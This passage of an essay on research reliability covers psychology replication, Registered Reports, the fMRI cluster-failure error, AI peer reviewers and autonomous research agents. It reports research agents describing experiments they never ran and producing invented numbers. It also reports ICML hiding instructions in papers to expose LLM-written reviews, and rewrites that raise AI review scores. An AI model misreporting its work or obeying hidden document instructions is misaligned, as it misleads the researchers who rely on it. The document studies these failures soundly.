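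Changed conditions explain the whole pattern less convincingly. They should strengthen some effects and weaken others, yet the replication found a smaller effect in 80% of the papers with comparable figures. Changed conditions could still explain this if the original researchers had tuned their procedures so well that any change weakened the effect, but selective publication predicts the same shrinkage without that assumption.

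The original papers also contain too many positive results. In a sample of 200 papers, 89.6% of 3,066 claims were statistically significant. Even if every hypothesis had been true, the studies would have needed an average power of about 90% to reach this rate without bias, far above the 24% that Smaldino and McElreath found for small effects. Some of the effects were surely larger and easier to detect. The excess of positive results predates the replication attempts, so they cannot explain it.

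Researchers can also settle the argument about conditions in advance, which makes it harder for believers who approved the design to blame it if the effect doesn't appear. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, asked 15 experts who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who rejected it to agree on a design for repeating his first experiment. Participants then guessed correctly 49.89% of the time.

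### Registered Reports

In 2011, Simmons and colleagues proposed that authors disclose all their measures, conditions and exclusions, and how they chose their sample size. They also suggested a minimum of 20 participants per group, which they later called comically low because it is too few to reliably show that men weigh more than women. When they checked three leading journals, they found 23 articles that mentioned these recommendations. The articles most often cited only the minimum sample size, and just four reported following the full disclosure rules.

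Simmons and colleagues now favor preregistration, in which researchers file a dated plan of their methods and analyses before collecting data. Readers can then see which analyses were added later. But a journal can still reject a preregistered study because its result is dull.

A Registered Report closes that gap. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they have any results, so reviewers can still demand changes. If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal commits to publishing the study. After the data are collected, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan, and the journal publishes the results, whatever they are. The psychologist Daniel Simons proposed a journal of replications along these lines in 2012, alongside the account by Ritchie and colleagues. Kekecs and colleagues mention that the *European Journal of Parapsychology* had already used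 an early version in the 1970s.

The best-known comparison of ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports is *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens. They looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 Registered Reports. The data supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Authors choose the format, however, and may choose it for different kinds of study. Someone who doubts a famous finding has good reason to want a guarantee of publication before testing it, and more than half of the Registered Reports were replications. Among those that tested new ideas, the share of positive results was still only 50%, but authors might also save their riskiest ideas for the format, or those who choose it might be more careful. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap the format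 caused. Journals would have to randomly assign willing authors to one format or the other to measure that. But self-selection into Registered Reports doesn't explain the 96% in ordinary papers, which would require almost every hypothesis to be true and almost every study to detect it.

A badly run study can also find nothing, so a low share of positive results doesn't prove quality either. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021) therefore asked 353 researchers to evaluate 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers. The researchers rated the Registered Reports as clearly more rigorous and about equally novel. The study did not test whether the papers' findings would replicate.

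A study planned in advance can still produce a false positive by chance. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, repeated Bem's first experiment three times with a total of 26,483 participants. The first study found no precognition, but an unplanned analysis suggested that people guessed slightly worse than chance. A second study, designed in advance to test this, found the same effect, with 49.65% of 127,000 guesses correct (*p* = 0.013). In many fields, researchers would have published this as a replicated discovery. In the third study, 50.07% of 217,800 guesses were correct, which was no longer below the 50% expected by chance.

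## Brain-imaging software: one shared tool, the same error in many laboratories

A neuroscientist who ran one planned test could have a 30% chance of finding an effect that did not exist, compared with 5% for a psychologist who did the same. The neuroscientist's risk was higher because the software she shared with much of her field contained an error. Of the historical cases, this one most closely resembles a field that relies on a few AI models.

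Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a region are more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there. Oxygen changes the magnetic properties of blood, and a scanner can detect the difference. The image consists of small boxes called voxels, often about 3 millimeters across. Researchers test whether each voxel's signal follows a task the volunteer is doing or differs between two groups of people.

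*Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* puts a typical whole-brain scan at roughly 50,000 voxels. At the usual 5% threshold, about 2,500 of them would look active in a scan containing only noise. Demanding much stronger evidence from every voxel would cause researchers to miss many real effects, so most prefer to test clusters of neighboring voxels.

The software first marks every voxel that passes an initial threshold. By chance, 1% of voxels pass a loose threshold and 0.1% pass a strict one. The software then joins marked voxels that touch and discards any cluster below a certain size, because noise easily pushes a single voxel over the threshold but rarely a whole patch. The size cutoff is meant to ensure that noise produces a surviving cluster, anywhere in the brain, in only 5% of experiments. How often noise produces such a cluster depends on how similar the noise is in nearby voxels,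 so the developers had to build in a description of the noise.

### Three million analyses with nothing to find

Brain scans are expensive, so researchers had mostly checked these methods on simulated data, which lack much of the complicated noise in real scans. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) used real scans from an online archive, taken while 499 healthy volunteers rested. They analyzed the scans with the three main packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, as if the volunteers had been doing a task.

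Their preprint, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), describes the procedure. They invented a task schedule, such as 10 seconds of activity followed by 10 seconds of rest. They drew 20 people at random, split them into two groups of ten, and used the software to look for regions that responded differently between the groups. Nobody had done the task and both groups came from the same healthy population, so any such region was a false positive. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings and ran similar tests on single groups, for a total of about 3 million analyses. About 5% of the analyses should have contained a false positive.

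The first three rows of the table give the actual rates for two groups of ten from Beijing, with the images blurred by 8 millimeters, a common preparatory step. These rates come from the researchers' later *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (2017). The ranges for most tests come from *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (2017), in which Cox, Chen and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, re-examined the published results.

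| Cluster test | Analyses with at least one false cluster |
|---|---|
| SPM, loose threshold | 13–20% |
| FSL, loose threshold | 14–18% |
| AFNI, loose threshold | 23–31% |
| Most tests in all packages, loose threshold | 15–40% |
| Most tests in all packages, strict threshold | 5–15% |
| Worst case (FSL, loose threshold, one group of 40) | 70% |
| Strict threshold, but keeping any cluster of about ten voxels | 50–90% |

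The last row is a rule of thumb that many researchers used instead of calculating a cutoff. The worst-case figure of 70% is the chance of finding at least one false cluster. Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) points out that this does not mean 70% of reported clusters are false, because an experiment may also find many real ones.

Tests of individual voxels, however, kept the false-positive rate within 5%, and a cautious option in FSL called FLAME1 often did too. A permutation test had a rate of about 5% when comparing two groups. It shuffles people between the groups thousands of times, records the size of the largest cluster after each shuffle, and sets its cutoff from those sizes, so it needs no built-in description of the noise.

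### The wrong curve, and a bug

All three packages relied on the same description. If two voxels are a distance *r* apart, their noise was supposed to have the correlation

exp(−*r*² / 2*b*²)

where *b* sets how far the similarity reaches. This is a Gaussian curve, which falls almost to zero quite quickly. If *b* is 3.4 millimeters, the correlation is 0.34 at 5 millimeters and 0.013 at 10.

Real noise follows this curve at short distances but then falls off much more slowly. Cox and colleagues got a good fit by mixing in a second term:

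*a* exp(−*r*² / 2*b*²) + (1 − *a*) exp(−*r* / *c*)

Suppose the second term has a weight of only one-fifth and *c* is 10 millimeters. The correlation at 10 millimeters is then 0.084, more than six times as high as before. Voxels that far apart cross the threshold together more often than the developers allowed for, so noise forms larger clusters and more of them exceed the cutoff. A loose threshold makes this worse because it produces wide clusters. A strict threshold produces small clusters, and the Gaussian curve is nearly right over short distances.

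The packages also treated the noise as equally smooth throughout the brain, but its smoothness varied. False clusters appeared most often where smoothness was high, especially in the posterior cingulate, a region near the midline toward the back of the brain.

Eklund and colleagues also found a 15-year-old bug in AFNI while testing the packages. One of its programs generated artificial noise, smoothed it, and measured how large the clusters were. The smoothing treated the space outside the image as zeros, which weakened the noise near the edges and made the cutoffs slightly too small. The AFNI team fixed this in May 2015 and logged it as a minor change. In one example, the fix lowered the false-positive rate from 31.0% to 27.1% under the loose threshold and from 11.5% to 8.6% under the strict one. Several news outlets still focused on the bug. In its teaching slides, the AFNI team calls the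 Gaussian assumption a "much bigger flaw", one that FSL and SPM had shared for years.

### Why agreement was not confirmation

If other laboratories had wanted to check a published false cluster, rerunning the original data through the same package would have reproduced it. Switching from AFNI to SPM would have avoided the bug but not the Gaussian assumption. A reviewer would have seen a standard program, the recommended correction and a significant result. None of these checks would have tested the Gaussian assumption, so doing many of them would have been little better than doing one.

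A check that did not rely on the assumption could give a very different result. In a real experiment on how people process words and objects, FSL's ordinary method gave one cluster a *p*-value of 0.018, which counts as significant, while the permutation test gave it 0.249, which does not.

Trusting only the most significant clusters protected readers from false positives less than it should have. A 1% significance level should produce a fifth as many false positives as a 5% level, but *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) found that it produced 69% as many in 18,000 analyses of resting scans, even with the strict threshold for voxels.

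Replication with new volunteers was a better check, because the noise in their scans was different. If two laboratories each have a 30% chance of finding a false cluster, both will find one 9% of the time, compared with 0.25% at the advertised rate of 5%. But a second false cluster looks like confirmation only if it appears in the same place as the first. That would seldom happen if noise were spread evenly over the brain, but false clusters tended to appear in the same regions. Two laboratories that both reported activity in the posterior cingulate might therefore have found only the place where the software failed most often.

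Many researchers left the setting that mattered most, the threshold, at its default. About 70% of studies using SPM kept its strict default, and about 65% of studies using FSL kept its loose one. The underlying theory is accurate only at high thresholds, and in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, a response from SPM's developers, Flandin and Friston (2017) called the failure at loose ones "well known". If so, the knowledge had not reached many of the people using FSL.

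Eklund and colleagues could measure the problem because other scientists had shared their scans online through the 1000 Functional Connectomes Project. They wrote that they could never have found the bug in AFNI if its code had not been public. They also published their own scripts. AFNI's maintainers reran some of the simulations on the same scans and got similar rates, so the argument that followed was largely about how to interpret the numbers.

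### The replies and the correction

Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*, called the conclusions of Eklund and colleagues "unnecessarily alarmist". The 70% false-positive rate was the worst result among more than 3,000 cases. Judged by its own worst result, the permutation test, which did less well on single groups, had a rate of up to 40%. Eklund and colleagues accepted that leading with the highest figure had been too pessimistic. The AFNI team added a permutation test and adopted the longer-tailed curve, which reduced the error rates but left many above 5%.

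Flandin and Friston interpreted the same results as support for the standard methods. They repeated the two-group comparison in SPM with the strict threshold and got acceptable error rates. They also objected that every volunteer had the same fictitious schedule. If something in all the scans happened to rise and fall with that schedule, the software would be right to report it.

Eklund and colleagues tested this objection by giving each volunteer a different random schedule, and the error rates did not fall. But the critics were partly right about single groups. In the scans from Oulu, in Finland, signals near large veins lined up with the invented tasks, which had distorted the permutation test's results too. Removing such signals and testing for both increases and decreases brought the permutation test's error rate back to about 5%, but did not fix FSL's ordinary method.

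The paper's best-known number was wrong. It said its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, which was roughly the entire literature. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, Nichols said he regretted this and made a rough estimate. About 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, and 79% of those used clusters, leaving about 15,000. Some 24% of these, or about 3,600 papers, used the loose threshold or an even looser one. The journal, *PNAS*, at first declined to print a correction because it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but soon agreed. In 2018 Eklund and colleagues estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 papers used the most problematic setting.

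Nichols estimated that another 13,000 papers had not corrected for multiple tests at all. This problem was more common than the loose threshold, and any attentive reader could have spotted it by reading the papers.

Nobody knows how many of the 2,500 papers reached false conclusions. Strong effects would probably survive a better analysis, but clusters that barely reached significance might not. Few teams had archived their data, so even after researchers found the error in their tools, they could not recheck or correct most of the results.

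### How AI models differ

In 2016, a neuroscientist could record which version of AFNI she had used, run it again, and read its code. Users of commercial AI models often can't do any of this. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers in language research. Nearly half of those published since 2023 used a closed model (one that outsiders can use but not download) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A third of the papers that used these companies' closed models relied on at least one that its maker had since shut down. Only 14% of mentions gave the exact version. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counts 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of these, 57 came out after Anthropic had retired the model, so readers could not rerun those experiments with it.

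Even while a model is available, its faults are hard to trace. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that a commercial chatbot may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters and search tools, any of which the company can change. Users also can't make it fully deterministic, so the same question may get different answers. Researchers can download and keep open-weight models, which solves the problem of changing versions, but the makers may not disclose the training data.

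Part of the 2016 method would still work with AI models. Eklund and colleagues tested each package as a whole and counted false positives before they looked for the cause. Researchers could likewise give a model data that contain no effect and count how often it reports one. But the count would apply only to the version they tested, and they might never find a faulty assumption they could fix, like the Gaussian curve in the imaging software.

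Researchers can still read any analysis code that an AI system writes. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) built an AI system for brain-imaging research and used it to test a claim about schizophrenia in many ways. A coding agent counted every significant result as support for the claim, including results in the opposite direction, so the support looked nearly universal. The system's automated review missed the error. A human found it by inspecting the code and the results, and after the correction only 12 of 24 comparisons supported the claim.

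Rerunning the code is not enough to catch mistakes, however. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had two AI models judge claims about Alzheimer's disease using patient data. Rerunning the models' code could reproduce every number they reported, but each model disagreed with the experts' conclusions 27% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was more often too certain and GPT-6 Astra more often too cautious, so comparing the two would have exposed some of their mistakes.

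AI models may also look more independent of one another than they are, because their answers vary. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (*AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, 2026) ran two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on the same data about immigration and support for social policy. Codex varied its methods about as much as human teams did, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many analyses. Most of the agents' estimates were close to the human ones. But on a measure that combined several survey questions, both agents' estimates differed from the human teams' in the same direction, apparently because both agents built the measure from a more uniform set of questions. A researcher who used one agent to check the other on that measure would have seen them agree.

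## AI reviewers at computer science conferences: what they catch and miss

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do in other fields. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning, received 11,603 submissions for 2025, according to the ICLR (2026) fact sheet. For 2026 it received 19,525, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, according to the ICLR (2026) retrospective. With so many papers to review, many reviewers have turned to AI, and one conference has commissioned its own AI reviews. Researchers have since tested how good AI reviewers are, partly on papers from other sciences.

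### How many reviews AI already writes

Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that 21% of the ICLR reviews were fully AI-generated. To measure its detector's false positive rate, the company ran it on reviews from 2022, when hardly any reviewer could have used AI. The detector classed none of them as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited by AI.

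That test does not cover a reviewer in 2026 who writes her own criticisms and asks a chatbot to polish them. *Sem-Detect* (2026) introduces a detector based on the meaning of a review and compares it with Pangram's on reviews of about 600 ICLR papers. Pangram's detector classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and 32% as human reviews refined by AI. The new detector classed 5% as AI-generated and 61% as AI-refined human reviews. Both found signs of AI in more than half of the reviews, but they gave different estimates of how often a person had done the judging. That difference matters because a polished human review still adds another person's check, while a generated one may add only another run of the same model.

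ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it. The organizers ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh each paper's reviews, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs could consider this when judging a review's quality.

### The official AI reviews at AAAI-26

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) supplied AI reviews itself for its 2026 conference. All 22,977 papers that reached full review received one, clearly labeled, alongside at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

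The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and could search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it.

Authors, reviewers and senior committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review, and answered on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising issues the respondents had not considered (0.61 points). But respondents thought that AI reviews overemphasized minor issues and contained more technical errors than human reviews did.

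Different mixes of people judged the two kinds of review, which complicates the comparison. Authors supplied 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. An author has more reason to resent a human review, because it comes with a score that can get the paper rejected. The preference for AI reviews was weaker among reviewers and committee members than among authors.

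The respondents were also volunteers, and they were giving their impressions because nobody knew how many errors the papers contained. Among reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said that it had changed their view of the paper.

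### What 45 scientists made of the criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check reviewers' criticisms one at a time. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals for which the human reviews and original manuscript were public. Three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, read the manuscripts along with any supplementary files and code, and each wrote up to five criticisms per paper. Then 45 scientists from matching subfields spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 human and AI criticisms was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

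GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer the scientists rated best on each paper and 36.2% for the one they rated worst. The other two AI reviewers did not differ significantly from the best human on this measure. All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human (82% to 86% of their criticisms were correct, compared with 92%), but they raised more important points.

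A reviewer can raise a percentage of this kind by leaving out weak points. Kim, Yoon and colleagues regard the limit of five criticisms as a handicap for the AI reviewers, but it may also have helped the AIs by forcing them to choose. The human reviewers had no limit and wrote much longer lists. By the scientists' ratings, 544 criticisms from the best human reviewers passed all three tests across all the papers, compared with 259 from GPT-5.2. An author who wanted to hear about as many real problems as possible would have learned more from the human reviewer. In a benchmark built from the same study, GPT-5.4 made 27% of the good human criticisms when limited to five criticisms of its own, and 42% when allowed up to 15.

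The AI reviewers' most common weakness was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. A specialist replied that CERN, the laboratory that produced the data, keeps this material internally and that nobody expects authors to release it. AI reviewers also reported information as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution had not corrected for a known bias, although the manuscript described the correction.

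The AI reviewers did best at work that people tend to skip. GPT-5.2 checked the code behind a physics paper and found that the equations in the text did not clearly match the algorithm. The specialist who rated this criticism was impressed, and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

The AI reviewers also repeated one another. The researchers paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. In 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers, both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% of the pairs from two humans. Part of this gap arises because AI reviews were shorter, averaging about four criticisms, while human reviews averaged about nine. Even two identical reviews would match in only a quarter of their pairs if each had four criticisms, and in a ninth if each had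 nine. After a rough allowance for length, AI reviewers still overlapped about three times as much as humans.

A single AI reviewer would add something to a human panel, because about a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had made, and 82% of those were correct. But three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the points that the humans had made, so they would be a poor replacement for the whole panel.

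### Planted errors and fabricated papers

Ratings cannot reveal an error that no reviewer mentioned, so to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, researchers have to know in advance what is wrong with a paper. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. His first set of errors was too easy to catch, so he made subtler ones, partly by deleting information that a reader would need.

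The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details from one paper, along with the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. No system flagged that these were missing, although Simmons and colleagues had called for this kind of disclosure.

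Litvak did not count false alarms. The 11 systems he ranked made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including many duplicates. He used a language model to identify which comments matched a planted error, and he checked only some of the results. He also points out that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones in real papers.

Biswas and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind on the AAAI system, using 783 errors that a language model had planted in published AI papers. A single request for a review caught 43% of the errors, while the full five-stage system caught 64%. The full system caught 76% of correctness errors but only 45% of errors about a paper's significance. Its significance stage had caught 53% of the significance errors, so the system found some errors that it then left out of the final review.

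These tests did not measure how many of the planted errors human reviewers would have caught, and humans might do badly too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier experiment at a major machine-learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. Reviewers may not look hard for mistakes when they are deciding whether a paper is interesting enough to publish.

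Fabrication is harder to catch than honest error because a fabricated paper is designed to look right. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, gave AI reviewers papers whose results an AI system had made up. Depending on the type of paper, up to 67% scored high enough for acceptance when the threshold matched the conference's usual acceptance rate of about 32%. At a slightly lower threshold, up to 82% did. The reviewers sometimes flagged a paper as suspicious but still gave it an accepting score. They used older models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) and could not run code, so current systems may do better. The study did not compare them with human reviewers, who also take most reported data on trust.

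### How AI reviewers can overlap and still gain from pooling

AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms in the study with 45 scientists, yet pooling reviewers raised the catch rate for Litvak's planted errors from 71% to 93%. These results are compatible because reviewers who overlap heavily can still each catch some errors the other misses. If two reviewers each catch 50 of 100 errors and have 40 catches in common, together they catch 60, ten more than either catches alone. If their catches were independent, together they would catch about 75.

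To see whether AI reviewers share blind spots, we can compare the number of errors they caught as a group with the number that independent checkers with the same individual catch rates would have caught.

| What the AI reviewers caught | One reviewer | Pooled | Pooled, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors (11 systems) | 71% (best system) | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| All human criticisms (3 AI reviewers) | 27% | 46% | 61% |
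| Human criticisms that passed all three tests (3 AI reviewers) | 36% | 59% | 74% |

Pooling helped every time, but less than it would have if the checks had been independent. At Litvak's catch rates, 11 independent systems would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors. Some of his systems were versions of the same model, so he had fewer than 11 truly distinct checkers. Some errors are also hard for any reader to catch. But all seven missed errors were omissions, which suggests that the systems share a weakness. A reviewer can find a wrong number by examining the text, but must know what should have been there to notice a missing statement. Running the same model three times did not help it find more errors.

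Multiple-choice tests give a more direct measure of how often models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. For a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%.

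Models from the same company agreed more often on their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies, so better reviewers may also be less independent. Some of the agreement comes from questions with tempting wrong answers, which attract people too, but the cause makes little difference to someone who uses one model to check another.

More recent models show the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among the 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

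The benefit of several AI reviewers therefore depends on how people combine their output. Voting discards a correct objection that only one reviewer raised. Pooling all the comments keeps that objection but also keeps every false alarm, so a person has to work out which comments are right. The 45 scientists needed about seven minutes for each rating. At that pace, rating 364 comments on a single paper would take 42 hours, though removing duplicates would reduce the time. AI reviewers can produce criticisms for cents, but experts still have to sort them, and conferences are short of expert time.

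### What happened when human reviewers could use AI

Usually a person signs the review and AI plays a smaller part in it. Kim, Deng and colleagues studied this arrangement in a randomized experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers. One policy banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use a model to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors accepted either policy for 16,877 papers, and the organizers randomly moved 1,686 of these to the ban.

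The choice of policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. Area chairs rated them very slightly higher, but adjusting for length removed half of this difference. The researchers also compared reviews of the same 940 papers by people randomly assigned to one policy or the other. Here too, those allowed to use AI wrote slightly longer reviews, but area chairs did not rate these reviews higher.

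Many reviewers broke the rules, so the experiment compared less AI use with more, rather than no AI use with some. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. In a sample of reviews by people randomly assigned to a policy, Pangram's detector classed 48% as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy.

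The organizers tried to enforce the ban by hiding instructions in the papers that would make a language model include two telltale phrases in its output. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), they caught 398 reviewers breaking the ban they had agreed to, and rejected 497 papers those reviewers had submitted. This method flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, though the survey suggests that far more involved AI.

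Nobody knew which of the papers contained errors, so the experiment could not show whether AI helped reviewers find them. Reviewers might have caught more mistakes in the mathematics and fewer in the experimental design, and still have given the same average score. The researchers also did not measure whether reviewers who used AI made more similar criticisms. That is a real possibility, since 41% of the reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used AI to check technical correctness, which the rules neither allowed nor forbade. One survey respondent admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

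### Adding AI reviews or replacing human ones

Supporters of AI review point to the weaknesses of human review. AAAI had to recruit more than 28,000 committee members for 2026, nearly three times as many as the year before, and a pool that grows so fast will include many inexperienced reviewers. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review the same sample of papers, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI reviewer that reads every paper and tests some of the mathematics, for less than a dollar per paper, provides scrutiny that many papers would not otherwise get. Biswas and colleagues conclude that such systems can already contribute usefully alongside human reviewers.

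Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) reject this use of current systems in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They accept that human reviewers are inconsistent and biased, but argue that different people's errors partly cancel out while AI reviewers share theirs. They generated AI reviews of 60 ICLR papers and measured their similarity on a standard scale where identical texts score 1. AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the conference's own reviews. Reviewers who use similar wording do not necessarily miss the same errors, but the gap was wider in the sections on weaknesses and questions, where the substantive criticism appears.

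The researchers then had a language model rewrite the papers without running any new experiments. AI reviewers raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points out of ten, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Some rewrites may have made a paper clearer, and human reviewers might have preferred those too. But many changes were cosmetic, such as using words like "robust" more often, and some added interpretations that the results did not support. If a few widely used models give higher scores for such changes, authors have a reason to write for those models.

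Another of their arguments is weaker. Human scores predicted ICLR's final decisions better than the scores in AI-generated reviews did (0.82 against 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). But area chairs had read the human reviews before they decided, and ICLR had warned them about reviews that looked AI-generated. If the chairs gave those reviews less weight, human scores would predict the decisions better even if they were no better at identifying sound papers.

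The two sides disagree only in part. AAAI kept its human reviewers and left scores out of the AI reviews, and Baumann and colleagues do not object to AI assistance on tasks whose results people can quickly verify, such as finding references to papers that do not exist. ICLR did this in 2026 with a program that looked up every reference. The program raised many false alarms, so the organizers rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had checked it.

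Before an AI system influences acceptance, Baumann and colleagues want conferences to show that it resists manipulation and rarely raises false alarms, and to publish how it works. Waiting for such evidence has a drawback, because reviewers are already using AI in private, with whatever model and instructions they like. Several respondents to the ICML survey suggested that conferences provide an approved model and keep a record of its use. The area chair can at least see an official AI review and discount it.

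Better models might settle part of the argument, but newer models have not always done much better than older ones. In the benchmark by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 made 39% of the good criticisms that human reviewers had made, and the earlier Opus 4.5 made 38%.

A more important uncertainty is how people use an AI review. If they read the paper as carefully as before, even a mediocre AI reviewer adds some scrutiny. If they skim the paper because the AI review looks thorough, the conference may lose an independent check even though it appears to have gained one. The 2026 experiment at NeurIPS bears on this question by randomly assigning reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended help from a language model, or with more structured help. Area chairs then judge the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading. Their ratings will show which reviews they prefer, but not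 which reviewers catch more errors, unless some of the papers contain known errors.

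## Autonomous research systems: errors hidden behind a finished paper

Conference reviewers, whether people or AI models, mostly judge finished manuscripts. If a research agent did the work, the manuscript may misdescribe the experiments, and there may be no human author who knows what happened.

### From idea to manuscript

In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, one of the first systems meant to carry out a whole research project. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system comes up with ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyzes the data, and writes and reviews a manuscript. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

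The agent can go wrong at every step. It may search the literature badly and mistake an old idea for a new one. It may replace a large dataset with a small one to save time, or write code that runs but calculates the wrong thing. If it tries many versions of an experiment, it may write up only the best. It may also describe the experiment it planned instead of the one it ran. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives two examples from the AI Scientist's second version. In one project, the agent claimed to use two programs that simulate particle collisions, but its code generated its own labels and fitted a simple formula to them. In another, it claimed to use a quantum-computing package with simulated noise, but its code used a different package and no noise.

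An agent can also copy a mistake from the literature. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a coding agent that implemented a published model of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The original paper had left out a term, so the agent left it out too, and the program overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. People found the error through adversarial review and extensive testing; automated checks alone did not expose it. A second laboratory that gave the same paper to a similar agent could easily have made the same mistake.

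Ma explains why readers have trouble spotting such problems. An author has in mind a network of claims, evidence and assumptions, and turns it into smooth text that leaves out many of the connections between them. A language model can write equally smooth text even when nobody has worked out those connections.

### The AI Scientist in early 2025

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave the original system a topic (energy-efficient recommendation software), a starting program and two ideas. The system added ten more ideas. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers.

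The five failures did little harm because anyone could see them. Some of the experiments that ran were more misleading. One tested a way to estimate a model's accuracy with fewer resources and was supposed to compare four settings, but the code never moved past the first. The system also failed to rerun the standard method, so the alternative appeared to perform better, which its design makes impossible.

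The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, but missed their most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, so its rejections were weak evidence that a paper was flawed. Beel and colleagues tested the system on one topic with one small dataset, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The error rates they found are now mainly of historical interest.

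### What research agents do now

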